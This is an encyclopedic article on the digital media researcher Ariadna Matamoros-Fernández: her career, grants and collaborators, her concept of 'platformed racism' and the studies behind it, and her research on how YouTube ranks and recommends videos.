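# Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández: career and research on platforms, racism and online harm

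## Education, academic posts, grants and collaborators

Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández is a digital media researcher who studies racism, abuse and other harm on social media, and technology companies' role in it. She is Associate Professor in the School of Information and Communication Studies at University College Dublin (UCD). Until 2025 she worked at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, where she remains an adjunct. Her best-known idea is "platformed racism", a term she proposed in *Platformed racism* (Matamoros-Fernández, 2017) for racism that derives from the design, business models and policies of social media platforms, together with the ways people use them. She has also studied how YouTube ranks and recommends videos, humour that demeans marginalised groups, and the notes that volunteers attach to misleading posts on X.

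### Basic concepts

Platform governance means the rules, systems and decisions by which a platform such as Facebook or TikTok controls what its users may do and see, along with the laws that bind the platform. It includes a company's published rules, its recommendation algorithm and statutes such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. Content moderation is the narrower task of finding, judging and acting on posts that may break a platform's rules. In *Content Governance request for proposals*, a 2019 call for research, Facebook said it made millions of content decisions every week. Removal is only one possible outcome. For jokes that are lawful but harmful, Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar (2023), in *Humour as an online safety issue*, suggested that platforms might also publish educational material, as some did about misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic.

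An affordance is an action that a platform's design makes possible or easy, such as sharing, reacting with an emoji or posting anonymously. Affordances matter for harm because they change what happens to a post after someone writes it. Strangers can find a joke meant for friends through search, copy it and share it without its context. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues point out that the speaker's intent is then very hard to assess.

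The other two terms, digital methods and issue mapping, describe how she does research. Digital methods use platforms' own data and features (links, hashtags, rankings) to study society and the platforms themselves. QUT's research programme of that name ranges from computational analysis of large social media datasets to close qualitative study of single platforms. Issue mapping traces the people, themes and objects involved in a public controversy, in her case across several platforms at once. In an early example, a 2016 article, she and the media scholar Jean Burgess followed one week of #gamergate, a hostile dispute over women and video games, on Twitter, YouTube and Tumblr.

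### Education and academic posts

Matamoros-Fernández first trained as a journalist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. She then took a master's degree in New Media and Digital Culture at the University of Amsterdam, according to the UCD Centre for Digital Policy. Her QUT staff page, *Dr Ariadna Matamoros Fernandez*, lists the master's as a degree from the Digital Methods Initiative, the Amsterdam research group that did much to develop the methods described above. The two entries appear to describe the same degree.

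She completed her PhD at QUT in 2018 with the thesis *Platformed Racism: The Adam Goodes War Dance and Booing Controversy on Twitter, YouTube, and Facebook*. Goodes is an Aboriginal former Australian rules footballer whom crowds booed. QUT lists the thesis among a supervisor's completed doctorates, and the co-supervisors named there suggest that the supervisor was Burgess. QUT's *Assoc Prof Ariadna Matamoros Fernandez* describes the subject as how users' actions and platforms' design and governance interact to reproduce structural inequality. She had published her article on platformed racism in 2017.

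QUT later employed her as Senior Lecturer in Digital Media. Her undergraduate teaching included a unit on social media and the self, and she coordinated a postgraduate unit called The Power of Platforms. Her doctoral students included one who wrote on the social responsibilities of recommender systems, whom she co-supervised with the law scholar Nicolas Suzor.

Alongside the lectureship, she held positions in two research centres. She was a chief investigator at QUT's Digital Media Research Centre (DMRC). Bruns (2015), in *QUT Digital Media Research Centre PhD Scholarships for 2016 Entry*, described the centre's purpose as research that helps society understand and adapt to a changing media environment. Its work is broad in practice, and QUT's *Creating Better Digital Futures program* lists her work on humour alongside projects on digital inclusion in remote communities, media literacy and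 young Australians' views of the "social media ban". She was also an Associate Investigator at the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national body that spans several universities and studies what happens when software makes or shapes decisions about people. One report she co-wrote, summarised in APO's *Jean Burgess*, introduces four uses of automation in news and media: search, recommendation, content moderation and advertising technology.

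In 2023 the Association of Internet Researchers, the main international scholarly society in her field, elected her to a two-year term in an open seat on its executive committee.

She moved to UCD as Associate Professor in January 2025 and teaches postgraduate modules there on digital media and on managing media projects. Profiles from after the move contradict one another, but their dates resolve most of the contradictions. QUT listed her as Senior Lecturer in April 2024, which was correct at the time. By August 2026 it had changed her position to Adjunct Senior Lecturer but kept the old biography, which still described her as a full-time Senior Lecturer and chief investigator. The most recent entry, ADM+S's *Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández*, dates from September 2026 and lists her as an affiliate of that centre and an adjunct at QUT. It also describes her as "an affiliate at UCD", which looks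 like a mistake, since UCD lists her as Associate Professor. None of the 2026 entries indicates another change of job.

### Public research grants

Her largest individual award is a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), an Australian Research Council fellowship for researchers in the first years of their careers. The Australian Research Council (2022) lists the grant as "Taking humour seriously for online safety" (DE230101558). The responsible minister approved A$400,000 for it on 8 September 2022, and the public announcement followed eight days later. Most awards in that round were somewhat larger, up to about A$474,000.

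The project dealt with humour that harms women's wellbeing online. Dela Cruz (2022), in *Dr Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández receives Discovery Early Career Research Award 2023*, reported a three-year plan combining sociocultural theory, social media analysis and interviews. Users, community leaders and people from the industry were to help evaluate existing rules, and the project aimed to produce workable principles for moderation that reduces harm without restricting healthy expression. UCD and ADM+S date the fellowship to 2023–2025, whereas QUT's *Taking Humour Seriously for Online Safety* gives 2023–2026. A three-year grant starting partway through a year would produce this mismatch, though neither university explains it.

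The other Australian Research Council grant is a Discovery Project on TikTok, DP240102939, which studies how algorithmic recommendation shapes everyday cultural experience in Australia over time. According to the Australian Research Council's *Australian Experiences of Algorithmic Culture on TikTok* (2023), QUT receives A$263,104, and the project runs from 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2027, after an original start date of January 2024. Patrik Wikström of QUT leads the team, which includes colleagues at QUT and the University of Sydney. Matamoros-Fernández remains on the team from Dublin.

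In an early paper from the project, *In Search of a TikTok Baseline*, Wikstrom, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether some common stock of videos underlies TikTok's personalised feeds. They collected the app's generic feed four times a day from several Australian locations between May and July 2024, giving it as little personal data and interaction as possible. They analysed metadata on 5,100 unique videos with the help of a tool built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, and they conclude that TikTok's recommender both personalises and standardises what people see. A feed collected this way approximates what TikTok shows to someone it knows almost nothing about, and few regular users are in that position. The project therefore centres on a study in which users and creators donate their own data. ADM+S invited the public to take part in April 2025, shortly before a federal election (*What’s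 your TikTok personality profile?*, 2025). Volunteers receive a picture of how the algorithm has profiled them, and the researchers also want to know how people interpret the algorithm and how creators adapt to it to stay visible.

### Industry funding and advice

Before either of these grants, Matamoros-Fernández received money from Facebook (now Meta). In November 2019 Facebook invited proposals for research and advocacy on content governance while it was setting up its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews difficult moderation decisions. Meta's *Announcing the winners of the Content Governance request for proposals* (2020) names eleven winners from more than 140 submissions from 33 countries. Matamoros-Fernández was one of two winners from QUT. The other, Joanne Gray, later joined the TikTok project from the University of Sydney. Matamoros-Fernández shared her award with Amy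 Johnson. Their project started from the observation that companies cannot judge a joke by intent alone, and QUT's *Using positionality to assess humor and power on social media* sets out their proposal that moderators should consider the positions of power of the people involved.

The awards ranged from US$50,000 to US$100,000 for projects of up to twelve months. Facebook paid the money to the winner's university as an "unrestricted gift" and encouraged open publication. The terms gave the company a licence to use the proposal's text to run and publicise the scheme, but no right to approve or withhold findings.

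These terms address the crudest worry about corporate funding, that the funder will dictate the conclusions, but they do less to limit its influence over which questions are studied. Facebook's own researchers and policy staff reviewed the proposals and could favour projects useful to a platform. The winning proposal was to study how social media companies can assess humour better. A company can welcome that question because it presupposes that the company will keep judging speech and does not address whether its business model should change.

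The article that came out of the grant gives some evidence of how much Facebook's funding mattered. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues disclose the funding and declare that no competing interests influenced the text. They criticise the whole industry, Facebook included, for its reluctance to limit controversial humour that is engaging and profitable, and they want regulators to push platforms to treat such humour as a risk. They also find that Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok all give special protection to satire and parody without properly defining either. One finding favours Facebook, which they say had the most comprehensive rules on humour of the four companies. The article summarises the policies it compares, so readers can check this judgement. This evidence suggests that the funding did not soften their criticism. A single article cannot show whether the funding nudged the research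 towards better rules and away from other subjects, such as advertising revenue.

The UCD Centre for Digital Policy also lists the Volkswagen Foundation among her industry funders, without an amount or a project, though the foundation is an independent German research funder and not part of the carmaker. The two Australian Research Council grants total about A$663,000, and she shares the TikTok portion with six or more colleagues. The Facebook award, also shared, was at most US$100,000, so public money has paid for most of the research whose cost is on record.

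She has also advised companies and governments. UCD lists Meta, Google, Australia's eSafety Commissioner (the country's online safety regulator) and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, but gives no dates, subjects or fees. Such work can give a researcher a closer view of how a platform makes decisions, but it can also lend those decisions legitimacy. Academics disagree about how to handle this. At a panel in December 2024 that also included a representative of Meta, the political philosopher Jeffrey Howard argued that academics should educate platforms by offering frameworks and insights, not press for particular policies, according to Digital Watch's *WS #164 Strengthening content moderation through expert input* (2024). Matamoros-Fernández's published work goes further than that. The humour article offers platforms concepts and also includes recommendations for what they and their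 regulators should do.

### Collaborators and the book on WhatsApp

Much of her work is collaborative, and her collaborators tend to change with the subject. She has worked most consistently with Burgess, on Gamergate, YouTube recommendations and now TikTok. Burgess was the DMRC's founding director from 2015 to 2020 and then became associate director of ADM+S, according to QUT's *Distinguished Professor Jean Burgess*. Burgess and Suzor were also among her co-authors on a 2018 article about domestic abusers who use digital media to control their partners, and she thanked them both when she won the DECRA.

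Matamoros-Fernández has studied YouTube as a system largely with Bernhard Rieder and Òscar Coromina. Together they examined search rankings in 2018, mapped the platform's channels in 2020 and, with Erik Borra, studied in 2023 how YouTubers use links to make a living. Her main co-author on racism is Johan Farkas. For *Racism, Hate Speech, and Social Media*, they reviewed 104 articles to see which countries, platforms and methods researchers had covered, and how far they had drawn on critical theories of race. On online harm she has worked most often with Louisa Bartolo, including on the humour article and a 2024 study of YouTubers who behaved like bots on Twitter. Matamoros-Fernández also wrote with Nadia Jude about Community Notes, X's system of volunteer-written context.

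Matamoros-Fernández has written about WhatsApp with Amelia Johns and Emma Baulch. The three edited a collection of research for the app's tenth anniversary in 2020, on the role of chat apps in forming and mobilising publics, and later wrote *WhatsApp: From a One-to-one Messaging App to a Global Communication Platform*, published by Polity. As the title indicates, they argue that a substitute for text messages between two people has become a platform on which large groups communicate all over the world. One of her related articles is about "El Negro de WhatsApp", a racist meme that spread through the app. Another, listed in the bibliography *Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández*, is about memes and WhatsApp in Indonesia's 2019 presidential election. WhatsApp is difficult to study with digital methods because it encrypts messages and has no public feed from which researchers could collect them.

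Another book, an edited collection on platforms and society with QUT colleagues, does not seem to have been published. ADM+S still listed it as under review with the publisher De Gruyter in September 2026.

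## Platformed racism: the concept and the studies behind it

Matamoros-Fernández developed the idea of platformed racism by studying the booing of Adam Goodes, the subject of her doctorate. In her 2017 article, she traces this racism to the culture of social media platforms, by which she means both what the companies build and decide and the habits users develop on each platform.

Platformed racism has two meanings. The first is that platforms amplify and manufacture racist discourse. A platform amplifies a racist joke when its ranking algorithm shows the joke to people who would never have met the person who told it. It helps to manufacture racist discourse when its features give people a new form of expression, such as a wave of angry emoji under a post about immigrants. The second meaning concerns governance. A company's rules and decisions can reproduce social inequalities, but can also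 address them.

In *Hate Speech and Covert Discrimination on Social Media*, Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández (2016) reported that Facebook eventually removed groups with names such as "Kill a Jew Day", yet a group called "Death to Islam", with 868 members, was still on the site when they wrote. This contrast illustrates the second meaning. Two examples cannot establish that Facebook protected one religious group better than another, but researchers applying the concept would look for this kind of difference.

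She criticizes the companies' habit of presenting themselves as neutral. If a platform only carries what people say, its users are responsible for any racism on it, and the company only has to remove what breaks the rules. But if the platform's design and business model contribute to the racism, critics can ask the company to change those too. Other internet researchers were interested in similar questions. Her article came out in the same number of the journal as a special issue on "platform values", which Leurs and Zimmer (2017) introduced in *Platform values*.

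### The Adam Goodes controversy

Goodes played for the Sydney Swans in the Australian Football League (AFL) and was Australian of the Year for 2014. Crowds were already booing him when he celebrated a goal against Carlton with an Aboriginal war cry dance in May 2015, during the league's Indigenous round. According to the National Museum of Australia, Goodes was engaging more with his ancestral culture at the time, and had long believed that Aboriginal games such as marngrook may have influenced Australian football. One former professional soccer player tweeted that Goodes should be deported. The AFL did not apologise to Goodes until 2019, according to the museum's *Australian Football League (AFL) apologises to Adam Goodes*.

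Australians disagreed about whether the booing of Adam Goodes was racist. Even OHPI, a group campaigning against online hate, accepted that some of it was not. In its *Report “Adam Goodes for the Flog of the Year” Page*, OHPI separated comments that merely justified the booing, whose reasoning it thought might be racist, from tweets and Facebook comments it called clearly racist. This ambiguity makes the case a good one for studying covert racism, because a person could boo Goodes, or share a joke about him, and deny that race had anything to do with it. Counting only slurs would miss much of what happened.

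Matamoros-Fernández used issue mapping to follow the controversy on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. In a dispute like this one, the objects to trace might include a video of the dance or a meme copied from post to post. Studying the same dispute on three platforms helps to distinguish features of the dispute from features of each platform. For example, a Twitter hashtag gathers posts from strangers, whereas a Facebook page gathers people who chose to follow it.

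Matamoros-Fernández found that users' ways of disguising and amplifying racist humour and abuse had become entangled with platform features and algorithms that helped both overt and covert hate speech circulate. Platforms divide editorial work among moderators, written policies, technical infrastructure, and users who choose what to share or report. She found that this division obscured how much abuse there was and what kind.

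The campaign group's work shows that users did some of the moderating. The group taught supporters how to report posts about Goodes to Facebook and Twitter, and in OHPI's *Trolling the AFL with racism and misogyny* it asked Facebook to remove three memes, arguing that racist hate speech is unlawful in Australia. When removal depends on volunteers, the number of reports reflects how well people have organised as well as how much abuse exists.

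### Earlier studies: Gamergate and the Spanish far right

Matamoros-Fernández had tried out much of this approach before the article on Goodes appeared. For the Gamergate study, Burgess and Matamoros-Fernández listed the hashtags that appeared together at least 20 times during their chosen week. They also ran a crawl from about 350 starting points and set it to go no further. Limits like these keep a map of a controversy readable but leave out rarer material. The researchers also looked closely at individual items, including a song video about Gamergate that had only 525 views when they wrote. Gamergate was not mainly about race, so the study's main contribution to the later work on racism was a method.

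The Spanish study is closer in subject and much richer in data. It began at the University of Amsterdam, and Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández submitted it in January 2015, four months before Goodes's dance. They wanted to know how hate and discrimination could circulate on Facebook when its rules prohibited hate speech.

The researchers used Netvizz, a tool that extracts data from Facebook pages, to collect posts and interactions from 2009 to 2013. Their sample contained 15,638 posts from seven far-right pages (six parties and one association) and, for comparison, 32,343 posts from the Partido Popular (PP), the conservative party that governed Spain from 2011. They counted the most frequent words and the words that appeared next to them, and grouped these into topics such as immigration, Islam and insults. For each page and year, they then took the ten photos and ten links with the most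 likes, shares and comments. Two people classified the resulting 272 images and 306 links by hand, agreeing almost perfectly on the images and somewhat less on the links. The researchers also mapped which other pages each party had "liked".

The table below compares the PP's page with the three far-right pages that had the most discussion of immigration. The third column gives the median frequency of immigration terms relative to the number of posts and comments, and the last column gives the share of the most popular images that targeted immigrants.

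| Page | Posts analysed | Immigration terms | Anti-immigration images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plataforma per Catalunya | 3,362 | 30% | 75% |
| España 2000 | 1,997 | 8% | 31% |
| Democracia Nacional | 1,794 | 6% | 11% |
| Partido Popular | 32,343 | 1% | 0% |

The main finding is that the parties mostly avoided overt hate speech in their written posts but repeatedly associated immigrants with crime and danger. Their followers then posted slurs and threats in the comments. On the Plataforma per Catalunya page, for example, the Spanish word for "dangerous" appeared close to words about Islam 48 times in 2012 and 67 times in 2013. After España 2000 campaigned against a mosque in the town of Onda, one commenter urged people to throw Molotov cocktails at mosques.

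Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández describe this as a chain in which responsibility passes downwards. Facebook's rules make users responsible for what they post. A party that runs a page answers to Facebook for its own posts but not for its followers' comments, so it can leave the worst language to them.

### From a joke to a moderation decision

Two of the parties, Plataforma per Catalunya and España 2000, posted joke images that portrayed Muslims as pigs or as primitive people who favour stoning women. Tracing such an image through Facebook, as it then worked, shows how the parts of platformed racism are connected.

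The party uploads the image without Facebook checking it first, because by default users can upload anything. Followers like it, share it and comment on it. Images of this kind were among the most popular on the two pages, and each share gives an image a chance to reach people who do not follow the party. Facebook's ranking algorithm at the time, EdgeRank, also tracked what people liked and clicked on and recommended similar material, so someone who enjoyed one such joke was likely to see more.

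Facebook's rules prohibited content that "directly attacks people" because of their religion, and a picture of Muslims as pigs seems to fit that description. But Facebook mostly waited for users to report posts before reviewing them, and most people who saw the image were sympathisers with little reason to complain. If nobody reported it, the image stayed up without Facebook making a decision. If somebody did, a moderator had to apply rules that distinguished humorous from serious speech, and the joke format was a reason to leave the image up. Facebook did not explain its decisions to users.

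Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández did not trace what happened to reports about these images, so the last step is inferred from Facebook's rules and procedures rather than from a recorded decision. The example also raises a doubt about their categories, because they class such images as covert discrimination, and drawing Muslims as pigs is not very covert. The joke counted in the image's favour, and Matamoros-Fernández later studied humour as a subject in its own right, beginning with work on racist TikTok memes with Rodriguez and Wikström.

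### Later studies: Belgium and WhatsApp

After 2017 she applied the concept to smaller parts of platforms. In *Inciting anger through Facebook reactions in Belgium* (2018) she looked at Reactions, the row of emoji that Facebook added to its "like" button. The Flemish far-right party Vlaams Belang used Reactions to spread anger, and its audience responded with more emoji, some to express rage and some to repeat old racist tropes. Facebook contributed by choosing which emotions to put on the button, and the party built a style of campaigning around anger. The way Facebook governs emoji also leaves users free to give them new meanings, and a string of emoji can carry a racist message without any prohibited words.

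In her 2020 article on "El Negro de WhatsApp", she shifted her focus from public pages to private chats. The meme is a sexualised image of a Black man that people in Spain sent to one another as a prank. Martin (2021), in *Encoding Anti-Blackness*, remembers it from WhatsApp groups of classmates and football teammates, and describes how people kept adapting it to new occasions. Martin reads the figure as representing the African immigrant, whom the joke presents as a threat to the nation.

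In *'El Negro de WhatsApp' meme, digital blackface, and racism on social media* (2020), Matamoros-Fernández links the meme to a long tradition, in American popular culture and beyond, of turning Black bodies into a commodity. She argues that encrypted services facilitate and amplify what the sociologists Leslie Picca and Joe Feagin call the "backstage" of racism, the private settings where people say things they would avoid in public. Her evidence is a close reading of one meme, which can show how such a joke works but not how common similar jokes are in private chats. Encryption protects other users' privacy, but it also prevents a company from reading messages and moderating them as it would a public page.

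### The 2021 review of research on racism and social media

In 2021, Matamoros-Fernández and Farkas examined 104 articles on race and racism online, building on a 2013 review by the sociologist Jessie Daniels. They found that the research covered too narrow a range of countries and platforms. Researchers rarely reflected on their own relationship to what they studied, which matters when, for example, white academics decide which posts count as racist. Few drew on critical race perspectives, which treat racism as part of how institutions ordinarily work and not only as the prejudice of individuals.

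That last gap affects what researchers measure. Researchers who define racism as hateful statements can train software to find them. But Matamoros-Fernández and Farkas wanted more work on how users' practices and platforms' politics shape racism together, and software that detects hateful words is poorly suited to studying that. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández had already encountered this problem in the Spanish study, where they wrote that with textual analysis alone they would have concluded that the far-right parties did not use hate speech on Facebook.

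Giraud and colleagues (2025) took up this warning in *Learning from online hate speech and digital racism*, which discusses method using two projects about Islamophobia that together collected 4,075,153 tweets. They cite the review when warning that uncritical automated analysis can reduce racism to hate speech with clear linguistic boundaries, which a company can then identify, map and remove. They responded by rethinking how researchers use large datasets rather than abandoning them.

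### What platforms cause and what users bring

The concept depends on platforms themselves contributing to racism. The Spanish study offers the best check on this because it compares the far right with the PP, which used Facebook with the same buttons and rules. None of the PP's most popular images targeted immigrants, and immigration terms were rare on its page. Facebook's design therefore did not produce anti-immigrant politics everywhere it was used, and the far-right parties and their followers brought those politics to the platform.

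On all the pages, however, the parties kept their own posts fairly clean while followers wrote abuse underneath. On the PP's page, the abuse was mostly against Catalans. The pattern held whatever the party's politics, so the design of Facebook pages is plausibly part of the explanation. But politicians also tend to speak more carefully than their supporters in other settings, and the study has no offline comparison.

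It is also hard to tell why insults and talk of immigration increased on the far-right pages during the period. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández divided their counts by the number of posts and comments, so Facebook's growth alone does not explain the rise. But the Spanish economic crisis had begun in 2008, and these parties were known to have hardened their language about immigrants since then. The data cannot separate the effect of the crisis from that of several years of liking and sharing.

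A deeper problem is that Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández assigned "equal agency" to users and technology before looking at the data. They were following actor–network theory, an approach in sociology that treats objects as well as people as participants in events. This choice of method led them to notice buttons and policies that other researchers had ignored, but it is not evidence that the buttons and policies mattered as much as the people.

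They acknowledge that they did not examine how EdgeRank affected the spread of discriminatory posts in users' feeds, or how Facebook responded to user reports, and they recommend both for future research. This weakens one of their stronger claims, that their results confirm a "filter bubble" in which people see mostly what they already agree with, because their network shows which pages the parties had liked, not what appeared on users' screens. A direct test would compare the spread of similar posts with and without a given feature, but outside researchers can seldom run one without the company's help.

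The WhatsApp study stretches the concept further, because privacy and encryption sheltered the racism in "El Negro de WhatsApp", whereas algorithms and public features helped racism spread in the Goodes case. Both accounts are plausible, but if public ranking and private messaging both count as platformed racism, it is hard to imagine evidence against the concept unless it specifies which designs would lead to less racism. The Belgian study comes closest to doing this, because it identifies one feature that Facebook could change or remove.

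Johns and McCosker argue that attention to racism on YouTube often overshadows the site's capacity to bring people together against it. (Amelia Johns is also one of Matamoros-Fernández's co-authors on WhatsApp.) Their examples include phone videos of racist rants on public transport and the hostile exchanges around a recorded Māori haka in New Zealand. They contrast these with broadcasters' reaction to an earlier racial slur against Goodes. The second meaning of platformed racism allows for companies that address inequality through better governance, but it has less room for users who address it themselves with existing features.

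The present evidence supports the modest version of the claim, that platforms' features and rules affect the form racism takes, who sees it and who has to answer for it. Some features may well also increase the total amount of racism, but these studies do not measure that.

### How far the concept travels

A study of one national controversy can show that platformed racism happens, but not how often it happens or which platforms are worst. Matamoros-Fernández anticipated this objection in 2017, when she called the Goodes study a first step and argued that platformed racism differs by country and medium and needs investigation in each. She did some of that work in her studies of Spain and Belgium, but in all of these studies she chose a case where racism was already conspicuous, either a national controversy about race or the page of a far-right party. A study of ordinary conversation on the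 same platforms would better show how widespread platformed racism is.

Other writers have applied the term to new settings. *Platform Racism*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council in the United States, uses it to discuss far-right extremism. The essay emphasizes money more than Matamoros-Fernández's case studies do, accusing platforms of repeatedly selling advertisements with racist content to politicians, lobby groups and troll farms. It also credits Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with significant steps against the far right, but finds their progress slow and inconsistent.

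The idea of platformed racism, which began with a case involving a footballer, has also been applied to English football. Rosamond's *Race and Risk* (2022) cites the 2017 article when analysing the abuse of Black England players after their team lost the Euro 2020 final. Twitter took down more than 1,900 posts, and many people condemned the racism or sent the players messages of support, but Rosamond notes that the controversy kept generating traffic. If so, a platform can profit from outrage at racist posts even after deleting them, a problem that better moderation would not solve. More recently, researchers have interviewed the staff who run English clubs' social media accounts and used the concept to consider how racism online differs from racism elsewhere in the game.

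Matamoros-Fernández and her QUT colleagues Nelson and Suzor (2021) also made a submission about the glorification of Nazism to the United Nations Special Rapporteur on racism.

The clearest limit is still geographic. Cabanzo and Guntrum (2026), who discuss Latin America in a paper on race and technology-facilitated violence (abuse that people carry out with digital tools), object that research on the subject has focused disproportionately on the West. They cite both Matamoros-Fernández's 2020 article and her review with Farkas. In that review, she and Farkas had already criticised the research for having too little geographical variety, so it is as much support for the objection as an example of the problem. Her own case studies are Western, coming from Australia, Spain and Belgium.

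## How YouTube ranks and recommends videos

In their study of the Spanish far right, Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández did not examine the algorithm that decided which Facebook posts people saw. Matamoros-Fernández later studied this kind of algorithm on YouTube, first in search results and then in the "up next" list of suggested videos. Outsiders cannot read YouTube's code, and the code alone would not explain the results, because each day's ranking depends partly on how people responded to earlier ones. The software learns from what viewers click on and watch, and creators change their titles, subjects and upload schedules to suit what seems to work.

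### Ranking cultures

In *From ranking algorithms to ‘ranking cultures’* (2018), Rieder, Matamoros-Fernández and Coromina call this mixture of software, creators' tactics and viewers' habits "ranking cultures". They aimed to describe how rankings change and what they contain, without trying to reconstruct the formula. Matamoros-Fernández was first author of an early version, *Visibility matters* (2016), which the three prepared for a London conference on YouTube.

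From 9 June to 22 July 2016, they collected YouTube's search results once a day for seven terms: "gamergate", "islam australia", "islam", "trump", "sanders", "refugees" and "syria". They analysed the first 20 results in YouTube's default order. They measured day-to-day change with rank-biased distance, which runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. Changes near the top count most, and with the setting they chose, the first five places make up 86% of the score.

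The average score was only 0.02 for "islam australia" and 0.03 for "gamergate", and the same videos stayed at the top for weeks. For "trump" it was 0.80, and no video stayed in the top 20 for more than four days. Results for "refugees" (0.31) were fairly stable until World Refugee Day on 20 June, when new videos briefly displaced the old ones. Search seemed to switch between favouring established videos and favouring news.

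Popularity only partly explained how videos ranked. The most viewed "gamergate" video, which showed the campaign's main target, Anita Sarkeesian, on Stephen Colbert's show, never rose above 14th place. An interview with Milo Yiannopoulos, a former editor at the right-wing site Breitbart, held first place. Across the seven terms, channels that had developed on YouTube tended to outrank established news organisations. Rieder and colleagues concluded that YouTube gave exceptional visibility to "niche entrepreneurs", very active creators who thrive on controversy and loyal audiences.

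The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. YouTube had previously named watch time as a central factor in search ranking, but the researchers could not obtain watch-time data. A long interview that loyal viewers watch to the end might outrank a more popular clip because of watch time alone. The researchers also tried to connect ranking changes with the number of new videos, but their data covered very few days. For "refugees" they had six days of data and found a slightly negative correlation (−0.19), which became 0.95 when they shifted one series by a day. Time zones may justify the shift, but the researchers made it after seeing the data.

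The article's count of 7,262 videos reaching the top 20 cannot be right, because seven lists of 20 over 44 days have only 6,160 places. The researchers collected 300 results per search, so the figure probably comes from those longer lists.

### Platform observability

*Towards platform observability* (2020), which Rieder later wrote with Jeanette Hofmann of the Berlin Social Science Center, makes a broader case for watching platforms over time. Rieder and Hofmann object to the popular idea that regulators can hold a platform to account by opening its "black box". They give the example of a spam filter, which learns from emails that users have marked as spam. Every word in a new message affects how the filter classifies it, so an inspector will not find one rule that explains the result. YouTube's recommender is more complicated. One machine-learning model picks hundreds of candidate videos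 and another ranks them, and both depend on the changing behaviour of an enormous audience.

Rieder and Hofmann propose platform observability as an alternative to one-off disclosure. Its three principles are that researchers should consider a platform's effects on society as well as its algorithms, that they should observe it continuously, and that many different groups should be able to help produce knowledge about it. Rieder and Hofmann discuss getting the necessary data through agreements with companies, permanent public databases such as Facebook's library of advertisements, the data interfaces that companies offer to software developers, and "scraping", which means copying information from the website itself. Companies can obstruct all of these unless the law secures access. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers whose browser tool recorded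 the advertisements that volunteers saw. More access also creates privacy risks, and Rieder and Hofmann acknowledge that these may sometimes justify tighter restrictions.

*Outside the Black Box*, a review of the European Union's Digital Services Act, finds that the act starts to add observability measures to more familiar rules on algorithmic transparency.

### The "up next" study

Matamoros-Fernández applied the idea in *What’s “Up Next”?* (2021), written with Joanne Gray, Louisa Bartolo, Jean Burgess and Nicolas Suzor. "Up next" is the list of videos that YouTube suggests after the current one and can play automatically. Critics said these suggestions led people towards extreme material. In 2019, YouTube announced that it had made suggestions more varied, demoted "borderline" videos that almost broke its rules, and promoted "authoritative" sources. Little public data existed to test either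 side's claims.

The researchers collected data for 47 days, from 7 March to 22 April 2020, using the search terms "coronavirus", "feminism" and "beauty". Each day, one program retrieved the 20 newest videos for each term. A second program recorded the top five recommendations for each video, then repeated this twice, each time starting from the videos it had just recorded. The three rounds produced 100, 500 and 2,500 recommendations, which makes 3,100 a day for each term, or at most 145,700 per term over the whole period. The collection ended when YouTube changed its data interface and the researchers could no longer search for new uploads in real time.

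For each day, they listed the ten videos and ten channels that YouTube recommended most, leaving out any it recommended only once. The table shows how many of these reappeared on at least one other day at the first step.

| Search term | Videos that recurred | Channels that recurred | Most recommended channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus | 16 of 281 (5.7%) | 39 of 79 (49.4%) | NBC News |
| Feminism | 17 of 143 (11.9%) | 30 of 126 (23.8%) | TEDx Talks |
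| Beauty | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 22 of 70 (31.4%) | 5-Minute Crafts |

YouTube kept changing the videos but returned to the same channels. This is partly unavoidable, because a channel has many videos and so more chances to recur than any one video. The differences between topics are more informative. Channels were almost nine times as likely as videos to recur for "coronavirus", but only about twice as likely for "feminism" and one and a half times for "beauty". This fits YouTube's stated policy of promoting trusted news outlets on important public issues. However, the researchers had no comparable data from before the policy, and large news organisations were also publishing heavily about the virus.

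American channels held 14 or 15 of the top 20 places for "coronavirus" at every step. The channels of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) were absent, although the WHO was posting videos at the time and YouTube had told creators to rely on both bodies. YouTube therefore seems to have treated news companies as more authoritative than health agencies. Its recommendations also included misleading material. One frequently recommended video was an interview with Judy Mikovits, a discredited scientist, from a channel that critics had accused of spreading misinformation.

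For "feminism", none of the top 20 channels at any step described itself as feminist. Joe Rogan's podcast channel rose from 16th place at the first step, with 7 recommendations, to second at the next two, with 56 and then 286. The total number of recommendations collected grew about fivefold at each step, so the channel's share rose mostly between the first and second steps and then stayed about the same. Two of the most recommended videos at the later steps featured Jordan Peterson, a psychologist known for criticising feminism, and one of them was an interview with Rogan. Several Indian channels also did well with videos mocking the actress Neha Dhupia, who was then involved in a controversy over comments about violence against women.

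Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues conclude that YouTube prioritised male creators with strong anti-feminist views. This describes many of the leading videos but oversimplifies the channel results, in which TEDx Talks ranked first at every step and much of the rest was television news and entertainment. Some popular recommendations, including a talk on learning languages, had nothing to do with feminism. The researchers suggest that "feminism" may have a "data void", a shortage of relevant videos that lets other material fill the gap. They note that popular feminist YouTubers were active, so a shortage can only be part of the explanation.

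For "beauty", channels from TheSoul Publishing, the company behind 5-Minute Crafts, held eight or nine of the top 20 places at each step. The company's most recommended video was a collection of 100 cooking tricks. The researchers point to its frequent uploads and titles in capital letters as tactics for attracting clicks and getting the algorithm to promote its videos. They also found that the leading videos gave a commercial and stereotyped picture of beauty and showed few people of colour.

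The main limitation is that no real viewer saw these recommendations. The second program had no cookies or viewing history, so it missed the "recommended for you" suggestions that YouTube bases on a person's past behaviour. It also used an Australian internet address, which helps explain why the Australian version of *60 Minutes* did so well for "coronavirus". The starting videos were the newest uploads, but YouTube normally sorts search results by relevance.

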